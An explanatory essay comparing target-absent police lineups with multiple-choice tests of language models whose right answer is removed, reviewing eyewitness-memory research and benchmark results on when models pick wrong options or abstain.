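# What target-absent police lineups teach about testing whether AI models refuse wrong answers

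## Lineups and tests in which the right answer may be missing

A police lineup tests whether a witness to a crime recognises the suspect. The witness looks at the suspect and several other people, in person or in photographs, and picks one of them or nobody. The police sometimes suspect the wrong person, so some lineups do not contain the culprit, and any pick from those is a mistake. Psychologists have studied such mistakes in the laboratory since the 1970s.

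Tests of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have a similar problem. They often use multiple-choice questions, which normally include the right answer. Outside the test, a user or a search tool may supply a list in which every option is wrong. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (multiple-choice question answering), argue that a model that is good at selecting right answers will not necessarily refuse a list without one. To test this, they delete the right answer from existing questions, much as lineup researchers remove the culprit, and see whether the model still chooses an option. The result is an answer-absent item, a question whose listed options are all wrong.

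### How a photo lineup works

Yates (2017), then Deputy Attorney General, set out the photo lineup procedure for US federal investigators in *Eyewitness Identification*. The set of photographs includes one suspect, who may be guilty or innocent, and at least five fillers, people the police know to be innocent. The fillers should generally fit the witness's description of the culprit so that the suspect does not stand out. An officer, preferably one who does not know what the suspect looks like, warns the witness that the culprit's picture may or may not be in the group and adds, "You may not recognize anyone. That is okay. Just say so." The witness then sees the photographs all at once or one at a time. Witnesses who pick someone also say in their own words how confident they are.

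Fitzgerald, Rubínová and Juncu, in *Eyewitness Identification Around the World*, compared guidelines from 54 countries and found that minimum lineup sizes ranged from three people to ten. The minimum is six for photo lineups in the United States and nine for live or video lineups in England and Wales. Only 26% of the guidelines limit a lineup to one suspect, which is surprising because that limit helps police detect mistakes. When five of the six people in a lineup are known to be innocent, a witness who picks one of the five has made an error that the police can see and discount. If all six were suspects, any pick would look like a success.

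A pick of the suspect is harder to check, because in a real investigation nobody can look up who committed the crime. Researchers get around this by staging crimes in front of witnesses, who then try to pick out the perpetrator from a lineup. The experimenter knows whether each decision is right. Gary Wells, a psychologist who has worked this way since the 1970s, described the method in a 2017 lecture reported in the Association for Psychological Science's *Injecting Science Into Police Lineups*. Some witnesses see a target-present lineup, which contains the culprit, and others see a target-absent lineup, which does not.

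In *The Effects of Alcohol Intoxication on Accuracy and the Confidence–Accuracy Relationship*, researchers made two versions of a six-photograph lineup. The target-present version had the man from a scenario in position two or five, along with five fillers who matched his description. The target-absent version had another filler in his place. To check that the man did not stand out, the researchers gave 37 people who had never seen him a written description and asked them to guess which man was the suspect. They estimated from the spread of the guesses that, on average, 4.78 of the six lineup members were plausible candidates. Other laboratories use live actors. In *Supporting child witnesses during identification lineups*, 85 children watched two actors in a staged event, and each child then saw one lineup that included one of the actors and another that included neither.

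In a target-absent lineup, some researchers put a designated innocent suspect in the culprit's place, some use another filler, and Wells left the place empty in one experiment. Without a designated suspect, researchers commonly estimate how often an innocent suspect would have been picked by dividing the total number of wrong picks by the number of people in the lineup. Fitzgerald and colleagues note that this assumes the suspect is no more plausible than the average filler. That may well be false for real suspects, since police can come to suspect someone because they resemble the culprit.

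Gronlund, Mickes and colleagues (2015), in *Conducting an Eyewitness Lineup*, distinguish these outcomes:

| The witness | Target-present lineup | Target-absent lineup |
|---|---|---|
| picks the suspect | correct identification | false identification |
| picks a filler | filler identification (error) | filler identification (error) |
| picks nobody | rejection (error) | rejection (correct) |

Picking an innocent suspect has much more serious consequences than picking a filler. Pennekamp, Ramey and colleagues (2026) explain in *Does visual attention to diagnostic facial features predict eyewitness identification accuracy?* that a filler is in no danger of arrest. An innocent suspect, however, is already under suspicion, and the witness's pick adds to the case against him.

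The possible results of a multiple-choice question, with its right answer kept or removed, form nearly the same table as those of a lineup. An exit option here is any permitted way to avoid picking a listed answer, and a distractor is a listed answer that is wrong.

| The model | Right answer kept | Right answer removed |
|---|---|---|
| picks the right answer | correct answer | impossible |
| picks a distractor | wrong answer | invalid pick |
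| uses an exit option | mistaken refusal | correct refusal |

### Three formats for the test

The simplest format has no exit option, so the model must choose from the list. When the right answer is absent, every permitted response is wrong, and the tester learns which distractor the model prefers but not whether it would have refused. Some systems allow only this format unless the user adds an exit option to the list. Jev, which TypeSafe AI released in September 2026, assigns probabilities to user-defined options and cannot answer outside them. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho (2026) point out in *Jev in Medicine* that it must select an option even when none is correct. An ordinary chatbot can break the format and write that no option fits, and the tester must then decide how to score a reply that the instructions ruled out. Lineup researchers sometimes force a choice too. Pennekamp and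 colleagues did so with twelve lineups per participant, all of them target-present, and say that they can draw no inference about innocent suspects from the results.

In another format, "none of the above" is one of the listed options. It is the right answer when the tester has removed the original one, and a distractor when the original is still there. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025) covers both uses. Average accuracy was 73.8% on unmodified questions, 67.4% with "none of the above" as a distractor and 35.0% with it as the right answer. The fall from 73.8% to 67.4% suggests that adding the option lowers accuracy even when the right answer is still listed. *AQUA-Bench* (2026), which uses this format for questions about sound recordings, separates lists that lack the right answer but contain plausible wrong ones from lists whose options all belong to an irrelevant category. Models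 did markedly better on the irrelevant lists than on the plausible ones, which more closely resemble a fair lineup.

In the remaining format, the model can abstain, but abstaining isn't one of the listed options. Kim and Jung told models that they could give the letter of an option or the word ABSTAIN. The instructions also gave the scoring rule, which was four points for a correct answer, minus one for a wrong answer (minus a half or minus two in some runs) and zero for ABSTAIN. No listed option could earn the four points because the right answer had been removed, but Kim and Jung kept the reward in the instructions so as not to reveal this.

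### "None of these" and "I don't know"

To have good grounds for answering "None of these is right", a model must either have the right answer and find that it is missing from the list, or be able to rule out every option. "I don't know" describes only the model's own knowledge, so it can be true whether or not the list contains the answer. A model that abstains because it cannot solve the problem at all therefore earns full credit on an answer-absent item without detecting anything wrong with the options.

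ABSTAIN can mean that a model is unsure or that none of the choices is correct. Kim and Jung told models to use it in the first sense in one version of their instructions and in the second sense in another, so a tester can't tell from the word alone which is meant. To reduce this ambiguity, they separately analyze the questions that a model answered correctly in every repeated run when the right answer was listed. If the model picks a wrong answer to one of these questions once the right answer is removed, the error is hard to attribute to ignorance. An abstention on one of these questions is also more likely than on others to mean that no choice is correct, though the word alone doesn't establish this.

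A tester can also let the model either reject all the answers or say it doesn't know. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho used a set of 1,373 medical examination questions with four ordinary options, "None of the above", and "I don't know or cannot answer". OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol chose "None of the above" on 73.9% of the 115 questions where that was correct, but chose "I don't know or cannot answer" on only 8.6% of the 162 questions where that was correct. Pooling the two groups would give a success rate of about 36%, which is far from the rate for either group. The wording of the last option is still not quite precise, because it covers both a lack of knowledge and a flawed question. The set includes malformed questions and 100 questions about an organ that does not exist, and when such a question has no answer, the reason is the question itself rather than what the answerer knows.

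In *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models make that distinction. They gave 18 models more than 3,500 questions without answer options and asked for one of three responses: an answer, a statement that the question was ambiguous or lacked information, or a statement that the question was sound but beyond the model. They scored each kind of statement from 0 to 100, based on how many of the relevant cases a model caught and how often it was right when it made the statement. On knowledge questions, Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 72.0 for spotting defective questions and 29.0 for admitting its own limits. The small open model Qwen3-8B, run without extended reasoning, scored 69.8 and 4.0. The gap was smaller for GPT-4o, which scored 78.2 and 66.6, but in many models it was wide enough that a single "I don't know" response would have hidden a large difference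 between the two abilities.

It takes less work to ask the model afterwards why it abstained. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025), a model that has chosen "Unknown" is then asked whether the problem was too difficult for it or objectively unanswerable. The weakness of this method is that it relies on the model's own account of its reasons. The wording of the exit option also directly affects what models select. *SATA-BENCH* (2025) covers questions with several right answers, and one of its procedures uses the exit option as the signal to stop selecting. When "I don't know" replaced "None of the above" as that option, three small models tended to select too many answers, apparently adding wrong ones rather than choosing "I don't know".

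Lineups have the same ambiguity, and police practice does little to remove it. A witness who follows the script in Yates and says that she recognises nobody may mean that the culprit is not in the lineup, or that she never saw his face well enough to tell. Strictly, only the first is a rejection, but a record of "no identification" covers both.

### Caution and ability

A traveller at an airport carousel is waiting for a black suitcase that the airline may have lost. She can take the first case that looks about right, or wait until she sees her own case's scuff. If she waits for the scuff, she will take a stranger's case less often but miss her own more often. Her memory of the suitcase is the same either way, but she is using a different criterion, the amount of evidence she requires before she acts. Psychologists also call this response bias. If she had tied a red ribbon to the handle before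 the flight, she could have made fewer mistakes of both kinds. The ribbon improves discriminability, which here means her ability to tell whether her case is on the belt, however cautious she chooses to be.

Gronlund and colleagues argue that for years eyewitness researchers mistook procedures that made witnesses more cautious for procedures that made them more accurate. AI testers can easily make the same mistake. A program that always printed ABSTAIN would have a perfect record on answer-absent items. To detect this, testers must also let the model abstain when the right answer is present, and count how often it does. Kim and Jung made their models choose an option when the right answer was listed, so their figures show how often models refuse a list without the right answer, but not how often the same models would refuse a list that includes it.

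### Where witnesses and models differ

A witness must rely on one memory, often of a face seen for a few seconds, whereas a model can often work out the answer by reasoning. For example, one question in Kim and Jung's source material is about the ratio of toucans to parrots in a zoo with 15 toucans and 60 parrots, which a model can calculate before considering the options. If it calculates the ratio correctly and then picks an invalid option, it fails in a different way from a witness who misidentifies a stranger she only half remembers. Questions of pure recall, such as the chemical symbol for gold, are closer to the witness's task.

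The witness also usually sees only one lineup. *Policy and procedure recommendations*, written by six senior researchers, advises against repeated attempts with the same witness and the same suspect. Fitzgerald and colleagues explain that a face from an earlier procedure can influence a later choice, and that witnesses who pick an innocent suspect once rarely correct themselves. A model can answer thousands of questions without carrying anything over from one to the next. Kim and Jung queried every item independently, so they could give one model the same question with and without the right answer. Lineup researchers can't do this with one witness and one culprit, because the first viewing would affect the second. They mostly compare groups of people.

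A multiple-choice question has no counterpart to the suspect in a lineup. Once the right answer is removed, only distractors remain, and the usual scoring treats them all alike, so it doesn't separate dangerous errors from harmless ones as lineup researchers do. An invalid pick therefore corresponds to any pick from a target-absent lineup. Comparing a model's rate of invalid picks with the rate at which witnesses choose an innocent suspect would be a mistake, because the suspect is only one of the six people they could have picked.

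Finally, the police do not know whether the suspect is guilty. In 11 studies of real cases, covering 6,734 lineups, witnesses picked the suspect about 41% of the time, a filler 24% of the time and nobody 35% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science. The filler picks were certainly wrong, but the figures don't show how many of the suspects were guilty or how many of the witnesses who picked nobody were right. Test designers have an answer key, though keys contain mistakes. For example, the key to the toucan question gives 1:4, but another option, 15:60, is the same ratio, so deleting the official answer still leaves a correct one. Kim and Jung dropped 119 of their 1,237 mathematics questions, 72 because another option might be correct and 47 because the key looked wrong.

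The police procedure closest to an answer-absent test item is the blank lineup, which contains only fillers, so officers know in advance that every pick will be wrong. Guidelines in Lesotho recommend using one where possible, and Fitzgerald and colleagues think it may help screen out witnesses who are prone to misidentify people.

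## What witnesses do when the culprit is removed

In one experiment, Wells removed the culprit from a lineup without replacing him, much as AI testers delete the right answer from a question. He staged a crime 200 times, each time for a different witness, and told every witness that the culprit might not be in the lineup. A random half then saw six photographs, including the culprit's. The other half saw only the other five, all of innocent people. Witnesses in both groups could choose not to pick anyone.

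Wells, Small and colleagues (1998), in *Eyewitness Identification Procedures*, a review for the American Psychology-Law Society, give the results face by face. In condensed form they are:

| Choice | Culprit present | Culprit removed | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The culprit | 54% | not possible | −54 |
| Face 2 (innocent) | 13% | 38% | +25 |
| The other four innocent people | 12% | 30% | +18 |
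| Nobody | 21% | 32% | +11 |

With the culprit in the lineup, 54% of witnesses picked him, 25% picked an innocent person and 21% picked nobody. When he was removed, 68% picked an innocent person and 32% rejected the lineup. Of the 54 percentage points that had gone to the culprit, 43 moved to innocent people and only 11 to rejection. If every witness who could recognise him had also noticed that he was missing, about 75% would have rejected the lineup (the 54% plus the 21% who picked nobody even when he was there). "It's hard to see that he's not there," Wells said in the 2017 lecture reported by the Association for Psychological Science.

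Each witness saw only one lineup, so the inference that some would switch from the culprit to a filler depends on random assignment. Because chance decided who saw which lineup, the two groups should have had similar memories of the crime and been about equally willing to choose. Roughly 54 of the 100 witnesses in the second group would therefore have picked the culprit if he had been there, although nobody can say which 54. With 100 witnesses in each group, the 11-point rise in rejections has a 95% margin of error of about 12 points either way, so the true rise may have been close to zero. The gap between 32% and 75% is far too large to be due to chance.

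The usual estimate of false identifications, which divides the wrong picks equally among the five people, can be far off. Here it gives about 14% each, but if the police had suspected the man in photograph 2, 38% of the witnesses would have identified him.

### Wells's explanation

Some years before he ran this experiment, Wells proposed an explanation in *Psychology of Lineup Identifications* (1984). He argued that witnesses tend to choose whoever most resembles the culprit relative to the other people in the lineup, which he called a relative judgment. This works well enough when the culprit is present, since he is usually the best match. When he is absent, somebody else is the best match, and as Wells and colleagues put it, the process "includes no mechanism for deciding that the culprit is none of the people". A witness who makes an absolute judgment instead compares each face with her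 memory and picks it only if it matches closely enough.

Wells also reasoned that witnesses with poorer memories would rely more on relative judgment, and he tested this with blank lineups. He staged the theft of a video game in front of 192 students, who believed it was real until after the identification. Half of them first saw a blank lineup, with a warning that the suspect might not be present, and then a second lineup. Those who picked nobody from the blank lineup were less likely to make a false identification from the second one than either those who had picked somebody or students who had not seen a blank lineup. Wells and colleagues add that the procedure had little effect on correct identifications.

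This is good evidence that a blank lineup can identify error-prone witnesses, but weaker evidence of how they go wrong. A witness who judges every face separately and accepts a weak match would also tend to fail both lineups. Witnesses' own accounts are more direct evidence of relative judgment. In a study by David Dunning and Lisa Beth Stern, which Wells and colleagues cite, people who said they had narrowed down the photographs by elimination were wrong more often than people who said the face "just popped out". But Wells and colleagues give more weight to witnesses' behavior than to their descriptions of their thinking, and they describe the removal experiment as perhaps the best evidence for the theory.

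Taken literally, the theory is too strong. A witness who always chose the best match would never reject a lineup, since someone always resembles the culprit more than the others do, as Gronlund and Benjamin (2018) observe in *The new science of eyewitness memory*. Yet 32% of Wells's witnesses rejected a lineup of five innocent people, and *The Effect of Lineup Member Similarity on Recognition Accuracy* (Flowe and Ebbesen, 2006) puts the rejection rate for ordinary lineups at about half, both in laboratories and in police records. A workable version of the theory needs a criterion for how good a match must be, as well as a comparison between lineup members. Wells described his theory in words and did not say exactly how witnesses combine the two.

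### The rules written out

*Probative Value of Absolute and Relative Judgments in Eyewitness Identification* (Clark, Erickson and Breneman, 2010) turned the descriptions into rules that a computer can follow. BEST is how well the best-matching face fits the witness's memory, NEXT is how well the runner-up fits, and c is the criterion. Under each rule, the witness picks either the best-matching face or nobody.

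- Absolute rule: pick if BEST > c.
- Relative rule: pick if BEST − NEXT > c.
- Weighted rule: pick if wA × BEST + wR × (BEST − NEXT) > c, where the two weights add up to 1.

The weighted rule comes from WITNESS, a computer model of lineup decisions that Steven Clark published in 2003. The model represents each face as a list of numbers that stand for features. The witness's memory is another list, in which each of the culprit's features has a fixed chance of being right and otherwise takes a random value. The program measures how well a face matches the memory by multiplying the two lists number by number and averaging the products. Each run simulates one witness, and Clark and colleagues used 6,000 runs for every result they plotted. They set the decision rule themselves, so they did not have to infer it from the choices, as researchers must with people.

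Because the weights add up to 1, the weighted rule simplifies to BEST − wR × NEXT > c. The relative weight, wR, is the share of the runner-up's match that the witness subtracts from the best match. If wR is 0, she ignores the runner-up, which is the absolute rule, and if it is 1, she subtracts his whole match, which is the relative rule.

Suppose six faces match a witness's memory with these invented scores, in order: 0.30, 0.60, 0.85, 0.50, 0.40 and 0.20. The third face is the culprit. Removing it lowers BEST from 0.85 to 0.60 and NEXT from 0.60 to 0.50. The table shows the evidence under each rule and what the witness does with a lenient or a strict criterion. The weighted rule uses equal weights.

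| Rule | Evidence, culprit present | Evidence, culprit removed | Lenient criterion | Strict criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.55: culprit, then face 2 | 0.70: culprit, then nobody |
| Relative | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05: culprit, then face 2 | 0.20: culprit, then nobody |
| Weighted | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.30: culprit, then face 2 | 0.40: culprit, then nobody |

Under all three rules the witness moves to face 2 if her criterion is lenient and rejects the lineup if it is strict. So a witness who makes a relative judgment with a criterion can still reject a lineup, by noticing that no face is clearly ahead of the rest. This safeguard fails when one innocent person stands out. If faces 1, 4 and 5 had matched as poorly as face 6, face 2 would have led by 0.40 after the removal, a bigger lead than the culprit had, and the witness would have picked face 2 even with the strict criterion.

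Clark and colleagues also tried a variant in which the witness subtracts the average match of all the other faces instead of the runner-up's. *A multi-item signal detection theory model for eyewitness identification* (Yang, Burke and Healy, 2025) describes a related proposal, the Ensemble model, which compares each face with the average of the whole lineup. A variant of the absolute rule allows a pick only if exactly one face passes the criterion. With a criterion of 0.55, a witness following that rule would reject the full lineup above, because both the culprit and face 2 pass, but would pick face 2 once the culprit was removed.

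### Why the shift does not prove relative judgment

Clark and Gronlund nearly reproduced Wells's removal data with the absolute version of WITNESS. Gronlund and colleagues explain how this can happen. For many witnesses, at least two faces pass the criterion when the culprit is present. The witness compares those faces only to choose the best match, which is usually the culprit. When he is removed, the other face still passes the same criterion, and the witness picks it.

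The 75% prediction therefore assumes not only absolute judgment but also that no filler would have met the criterion for a witness who picked the culprit. Wells's figures make the second assumption doubtful. When the culprit was present, 25% of witnesses picked someone else, so under an absolute rule at least one filler must have met the criterion for each of them. Under the same rule, 43 of the 54 witnesses who would have picked the culprit also found a filler acceptable, and 11 did not.

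These counts may be wrong if witnesses use a relative rule, picking a face only when it is far enough ahead of the others. A witness who can't decide between the culprit and face 2 may reject the full lineup, then pick face 2 when the culprit is removed. If some witnesses did this, more than 11 of the 54 must have moved to rejection to produce a net rise of 11 points. The experiment shows only the totals, so the split of 43 witnesses switching to an innocent person and 11 to nobody is exact only if no one else changed their response.

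Gronlund and colleagues compare the episode with an older dispute about how people store categories such as "bird". In a 1970 experiment, people responded more strongly to a category's average member than to a particular example, even when they had never seen the average one. Douglas Hintzman later reproduced this result, which had seemed to prove that people store averages, with a model that stored only individual examples. The model compared each test item with all the stored examples, and it responded strongly to an average item because the item somewhat resembled every example and the resemblances added up.

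The objection shows only that the removal data can't exclude an absolute rule, not that witnesses use one. Fife, Perry and Gronlund (2013), in *Revisiting absolute and relative judgments in the WITNESS model*, found that the problem goes well beyond one experiment. They generated choices from the weighted rule with known settings, then checked which other settings would produce nearly the same choices. A purely relative rule with a criterion of 0.025 and a purely absolute rule with a criterion of about 0.08 both came within an average error of 0.05 of the generated proportions. This is possible because, in the simplified formula, a witness who subtracts less of the runner-up's match has more evidence left over, and a higher criterion largely cancels the difference.

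Choices are sometimes more informative. Clark and colleagues had found cases in which the absolute rule did clearly better, mainly when the fillers resembled the suspect rather than the culprit. In the most favourable of these cases, Fife and colleagues compared the rules at a point where both led witnesses to identify an innocent suspect 7% of the time. The absolute rule led them to identify the guilty suspect 37% of the time, compared with 22% for the purely relative rule. But a mixed rule with a relative weight of 0.75 could also come close to the absolute rule's rates for both guilty and innocent suspects. In that case, the data could count against a witness who considered only the differences between faces, but they could hardly distinguish a witness who mostly compares faces from one who never does.

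Gronlund co-authored the objection, this analysis and the review that reports both, so they are not three independent judgments. But the objection is easy to check, because the example above is enough to show that an absolute rule can produce the shift.

### Removing the culprit again

Flowe and Ebbesen repeated the removal procedure under quite different conditions. Their participants studied twelve computer-drawn faces for ten seconds each, worked on a crossword for five minutes, and then saw twelve lineups, with a warning that the studied face might be missing. In one experiment, some participants saw full lineups that included the studied face. In a later experiment, 72 new participants saw only the five fillers from each lineup.

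When the faces appeared together, participants rejected 34% of the lineups whether or not the studied face was present. Flowe and Ebbesen divided the increase in filler picks by the share of picks that the studied face had received and got 106%, compared with about 80% from Wells's figures. A value above 100% cannot be a literal proportion of people who switched, so it is best read as roughly all of them. The comparison was weaker than Wells's because the two sets of participants came from separate experiments rather than from a random split of one group. Participants also had to remember twelve faces without knowing which one a given lineup tested.

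The picks spread out more than they did in Wells's experiment. The filler picked most often in the full lineups rose only from 14% to 22% when the studied face was removed, while the other four together rose from 15% to 47%. Flowe and Ebbesen suggest this happened because their fillers were evenly matched, leaving no obvious runner-up. They asked other people to rank the fillers by similarity to the studied face. In the lineups without that face, the top-ranked filler was also the most popular choice 48% of the time, compared with the one in five expected by chance.

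Flowe and Ebbesen also ran the test with faces shown one at a time, which should make comparison harder. The shift was 84%, not significantly different from the 106% when faces were shown together. Clark and Sherrie Davey had earlier found equal shifts in the two formats. If side-by-side comparison caused the shift, one would expect a clearer drop, though Flowe and Ebbesen's estimates are imprecise enough to allow a moderate one.

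### Attempts to test the mechanism directly

Some supporters of the theory have described correct picks made by relative judgment as lucky guesses. On this view, a witness who doesn't recognise the culprit has no useful memory of him, so her choice of the "closest" face is random. McAdoo and Gronlund (2016), in *Relative judgment theory and the mediation of facial recognition*, tested this claim on faces with a ranking task that Kellen and Klauer had used with words in 2014. Fifty-three students studied 100 faces, half of them once and half three times. They then saw sets of three faces, each containing exactly one they had studied, and ranked the three by how likely each was to be the studied one.

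The informative trials are those where the studied face did not come first. If students who fail to recognise a face can only guess, that face should come second half the time, however often they saw it. If some memory remains, a face studied three times should come second more often than a face studied once. In these trials, faces studied three times came second 62% of the time, against 55% for faces studied once. In a second experiment, 115 students saw smiling people in street clothes and later had to recognise them with neutral expressions and in red shirts. The difference was smaller, 61% against 57%, but still statistically significant.

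So people who miss a face often still have some memory of it, and their second choices draw on that memory. The result counts against the lucky-guess version of the theory but, as McAdoo and Gronlund say, not against comparison in general, because a witness could compare faces using this partial memory. The students also never had to decide that nobody was right, because they knew every set contained a studied face. The interpretation is open to some doubt too. *Experimental validation of a multinomial processing tree model*, a 2022 paper on a model in which memory is in one of a few distinct states, notes that both such models and models with a continuous scale of memory strength have accounted for recognition data.

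Smith, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Absolute-judgment models better predict eyewitness decision-making than do relative-judgment models*, looked for cases where the two rules make opposite predictions. For example, a witness using an absolute rule should reject a lineup with poorly matching fillers more often than one with well-matching fillers, because fewer faces have a chance of passing the criterion, while a witness using a relative rule should reject it less often, because a moderately good match stands far ahead of the others. The same reasoning applies when comparing a biased lineup, in which the suspect stands out, with a fair one.

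Witnesses behaved as the absolute rule predicts. They were more likely to reject low-similarity lineups than high-similarity ones, and biased lineups than fair ones, and they were more confident in those rejections. Contrary to the rule, witnesses who picked the suspect were more confident when the lineup was biased, as if they were swayed by how much better he matched than the fillers did. Smith and colleagues conclude that absolute models predict decisions better and that pure relative-judgment models are "unviable". This is stronger evidence than the removal experiment because the competing rules could not both have predicted the main results.

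It has not ended the dispute. Flowe and Ebbesen had found the opposite pattern using drawings, with participants choosing somebody slightly more often when the fillers were less similar to the studied face (68% against 63% when the faces appeared together). Instead of concluding that participants used a relative rule, they proposed that people look over the lineup, see that most of the faces are poor matches, and lower their criterion for choosing. An absolute rule with a shifting criterion can produce the same pattern as a relative rule, so even a test based on opposite predictions needs some assumption about where the criterion is.

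*Relative Vs. Absolute Judgment Strategies in Lineup Decision Making*, a conference poster by Baldassari, Mah and Lindsay (2019), reports four experiments in which witnesses were told to use either a relative or an absolute strategy. Rates of correct and false identification were similar under both instructions. The strategy may matter little, or people may be unable to change it on request. Gronlund and colleagues had already warned that no manipulation was likely to make everyone in one group use a purely absolute strategy and everyone in another a purely relative one. Recent work often assumes that witnesses use some of both. *Using visual imagery to manipulate recognition memory for faces* (2025) describes the prevailing models as ones in which a decision depends on how well the best face matches memory and on how much better it matches than the others.

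### What an error rate can tell a tester

The error is well established. When the culprit was removed, witnesses still mostly shifted to an innocent person, even though they had been explicitly warned and were free to pick nobody. The shift also appeared with drawn faces and with photographs shown one at a time. Researchers disagree about why it happens, and the cause matters for preventing it. If witnesses accept weak matches, they need a stricter criterion, but if they choose a face because it matches much better than the rest, changing the other faces may help more.

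If an AI tester deletes the right answer and a model picks another option 68% of the time, the tester, like Wells, can't tell from that figure whether the model looks for the best available option or checks each option separately and accepts too much. Smith and colleagues' approach suggests a more useful test, which is to keep the most plausible wrong option, make the others worse, and see whether the model picks that option more often. If the option is already the best match, worse alternatives should raise its chances under a relative rule but not under a fixed absolute rule. A rise still wouldn't prove that the model uses a relative rule, because its criterion may have shifted with the options, as Flowe and Ebbesen thought their participants' did.

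## What language models do when the correct answer is removed

Because each witness saw only one lineup, Wells could only estimate how many would have picked the culprit if present but picked an innocent person when the culprit was absent. A tester can give a language model the same question with and without the right answer and count how often it makes the equivalent switch. Kim and Jung did this with 1,118 mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) with ten options per question. They ran each question three times in its original form and three times with the right answer deleted, which left nine wrong options. In the main version of the test, they told the model to reason in writing and to answer ABSTAIN if none of the options was correct.

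### Deleting the answer to a question the model can solve

The invalid-pick rate is the number of replies that choose a listed option, divided by the number that either choose one or abstain. Unfinished and unreadable replies don't count. Kim and Jung also calculate the rate on a separate restricted set for each model, containing only the questions that the model answered correctly in all three original runs. The lower rows of the table cover 340 mixed-subject questions from MMLU, an older benchmark with four options per question.

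| Model | Questions | Accuracy, answer listed | Invalid picks, all questions | Invalid picks, restricted set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.0-Flash | mathematics | 96.2% | 9.9% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5 | mathematics | 98.3% | 11.6% | 10.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | mathematics | 97.5% | 14.4% | 12.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | mathematics | 96.7% | 20.7% | 19.4% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | mathematics | 78.1% | 52.2% | 45.5% |
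| Qwen3-8B | mathematics | 91.4% | 11.0% | 8.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | mixed subjects | 94.0% | 46.5% | 42.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | mixed subjects | 75.9% | 40.3% | 32.7% |

A model's accuracy on ordinary questions is a poor guide to how it will behave when the correct answer is missing. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini-3.0-Flash were almost equally accurate on the original mathematics questions, but Claude Sonnet 5 made about twice as many invalid picks when the correct answer was removed.

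The restriction is meant to exclude errors due to ignorance. GPT-5 solved 1,080 of the 1,118 questions in every run. It made roughly 130 invalid picks per run, about 110 of them on those 1,080 questions, so ignorance explains few of its errors. GPT-4.1-nano solved only 726 questions in every run, and more than 40% of its invalid picks were on the other 392.

No witness study can apply this restriction. A witness who had just picked the culprit from a full lineup could reject a second lineup simply by noticing that the culprit's face was missing.

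Wells's figures imply that about 80% of the witnesses who would have picked the culprit chose an innocent person when he was missing, assuming nobody else changed their response. The corresponding figure for GPT-5 is 10%. The error can therefore be much rarer than it was among Wells's witnesses, though this isn't a fair comparison of people and machines, because the witnesses had only a brief memory to go on and GPT-5 could work out the answer.

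A model may also get a question right three times without knowing the answer, by ruling out the other options each time. Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, measured how much models gain from elimination. They combined the options from several questions about one passage into a single list, so that each question's options included plausible answers to the other questions. A model that recognises the correct answers should score just as well on the combined list. On a reading benchmark, Gemini 3.8 Flash fell only from 95.5% to 92.3%, but the small model Qwen2.5-7B fell from 70.4% to 46.7%. Kim and Jung's restriction therefore probably excludes questions whose answers the model doesn't know more reliably for strong models than for weak ones.

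The result for Qwen3-8B in mathematics needs particular caution. About 23% of its replies to the altered questions were unusable, mostly because they were incomplete. If the model tended to run on without finishing when it could not find its answer in the list, some of the incomplete replies might have ended in an invalid pick.

Kim and Jung tested two models on mixed subjects, and both did far worse there than in mathematics. Kim and Jung do not treat this as a controlled comparison, because the two question sets differ in subject, size and number of options. The number of options probably doesn't explain the gap, though. The mixed set had only three wrong options left per question, compared with nine in mathematics, and a shorter list should normally give a model fewer chances to accept a wrong answer.

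### "None of the above" as the right answer

*None of the Above, Less of the Right* compares language models with eyewitnesses, citing Wells on witnesses who pick someone when they should pick nobody. When "None of the above" replaced the right answer in MMLU questions, average accuracy across 28 models fell by more than half. The models ranged from 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training, a rough measure of a model's size). DeepSeek-V3, the largest, held up best, with its accuracy falling from 90.8% to 65.7%. Claude 3 Haiku and Gemma 2 9B both scored 80.2% on the original questions, but with "None of the above" as the answer, Haiku scored 20.6% and Gemma scored 38.5%.

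All of these models date from early 2025 or before, and much stronger ones have replaced them, so the percentages are no guide to what current models do. The differences between subjects are more likely to remain useful, but the paper gives two sets of figures for them. According to the abstract, scores fell by 14.6% in mathematics and 48.1% in business ethics. In the body, they fell by 18% in college mathematics, 20% in high school mathematics and 66.3% in business ethics. The business ethics figures would agree if the abstract's were in percentage points and the body's were a share of the original score, since 48.1 points is 66.3% of a starting score of about 73%. The fall in business ethics was more than three times as large as the fall in mathematics on either set of figures.

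The fall from 63.2% to 28.5% described in the conclusion is for a single small Llama model, which further training later brought up to 57.7%. This is another figure that is easy to misread, because it looks like the overall result.

Removing the right answer from some questions leaves another option that is nearly right. For example, if the right answer is "a fetus", another option might be "an embryo", the preceding stage of development. GPT-4o screened out such questions, and people checked a sample of 200. They agreed with GPT-4o 72.4% of the time, so the screening was far from certain. The paper also reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 for this sample. Kappa adjusts agreement for chance and can't be higher than the raw agreement, so at least one of the two numbers must be wrong. Some of the picks that appeared invalid may have been defensible, especially in subjects where questions are less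 exact than in mathematics.

Students also do worse when "none of the above" is the correct answer. In an experiment by DiBattista and colleagues, which the paper cites, average exam scores were 61.4% on ordinary questions and 41.8% when "none of the above" was correct. That is a drop of about a third, compared with about half for the models, although the students and models answered different questions.

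### Obeying the request to choose

Companies train chatbots to do what users ask, which on a multiple-choice question means picking one of the options. In *Wait, that's not an option*, Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024) tested whether models would still do this when there were only two options and both were wrong. The instruction was "Respond solely with A or B". In one question, the models had to add 0 and 0, and the options were 1 and 4. A model passed if it said that neither option was right or gave the right answer anyway.

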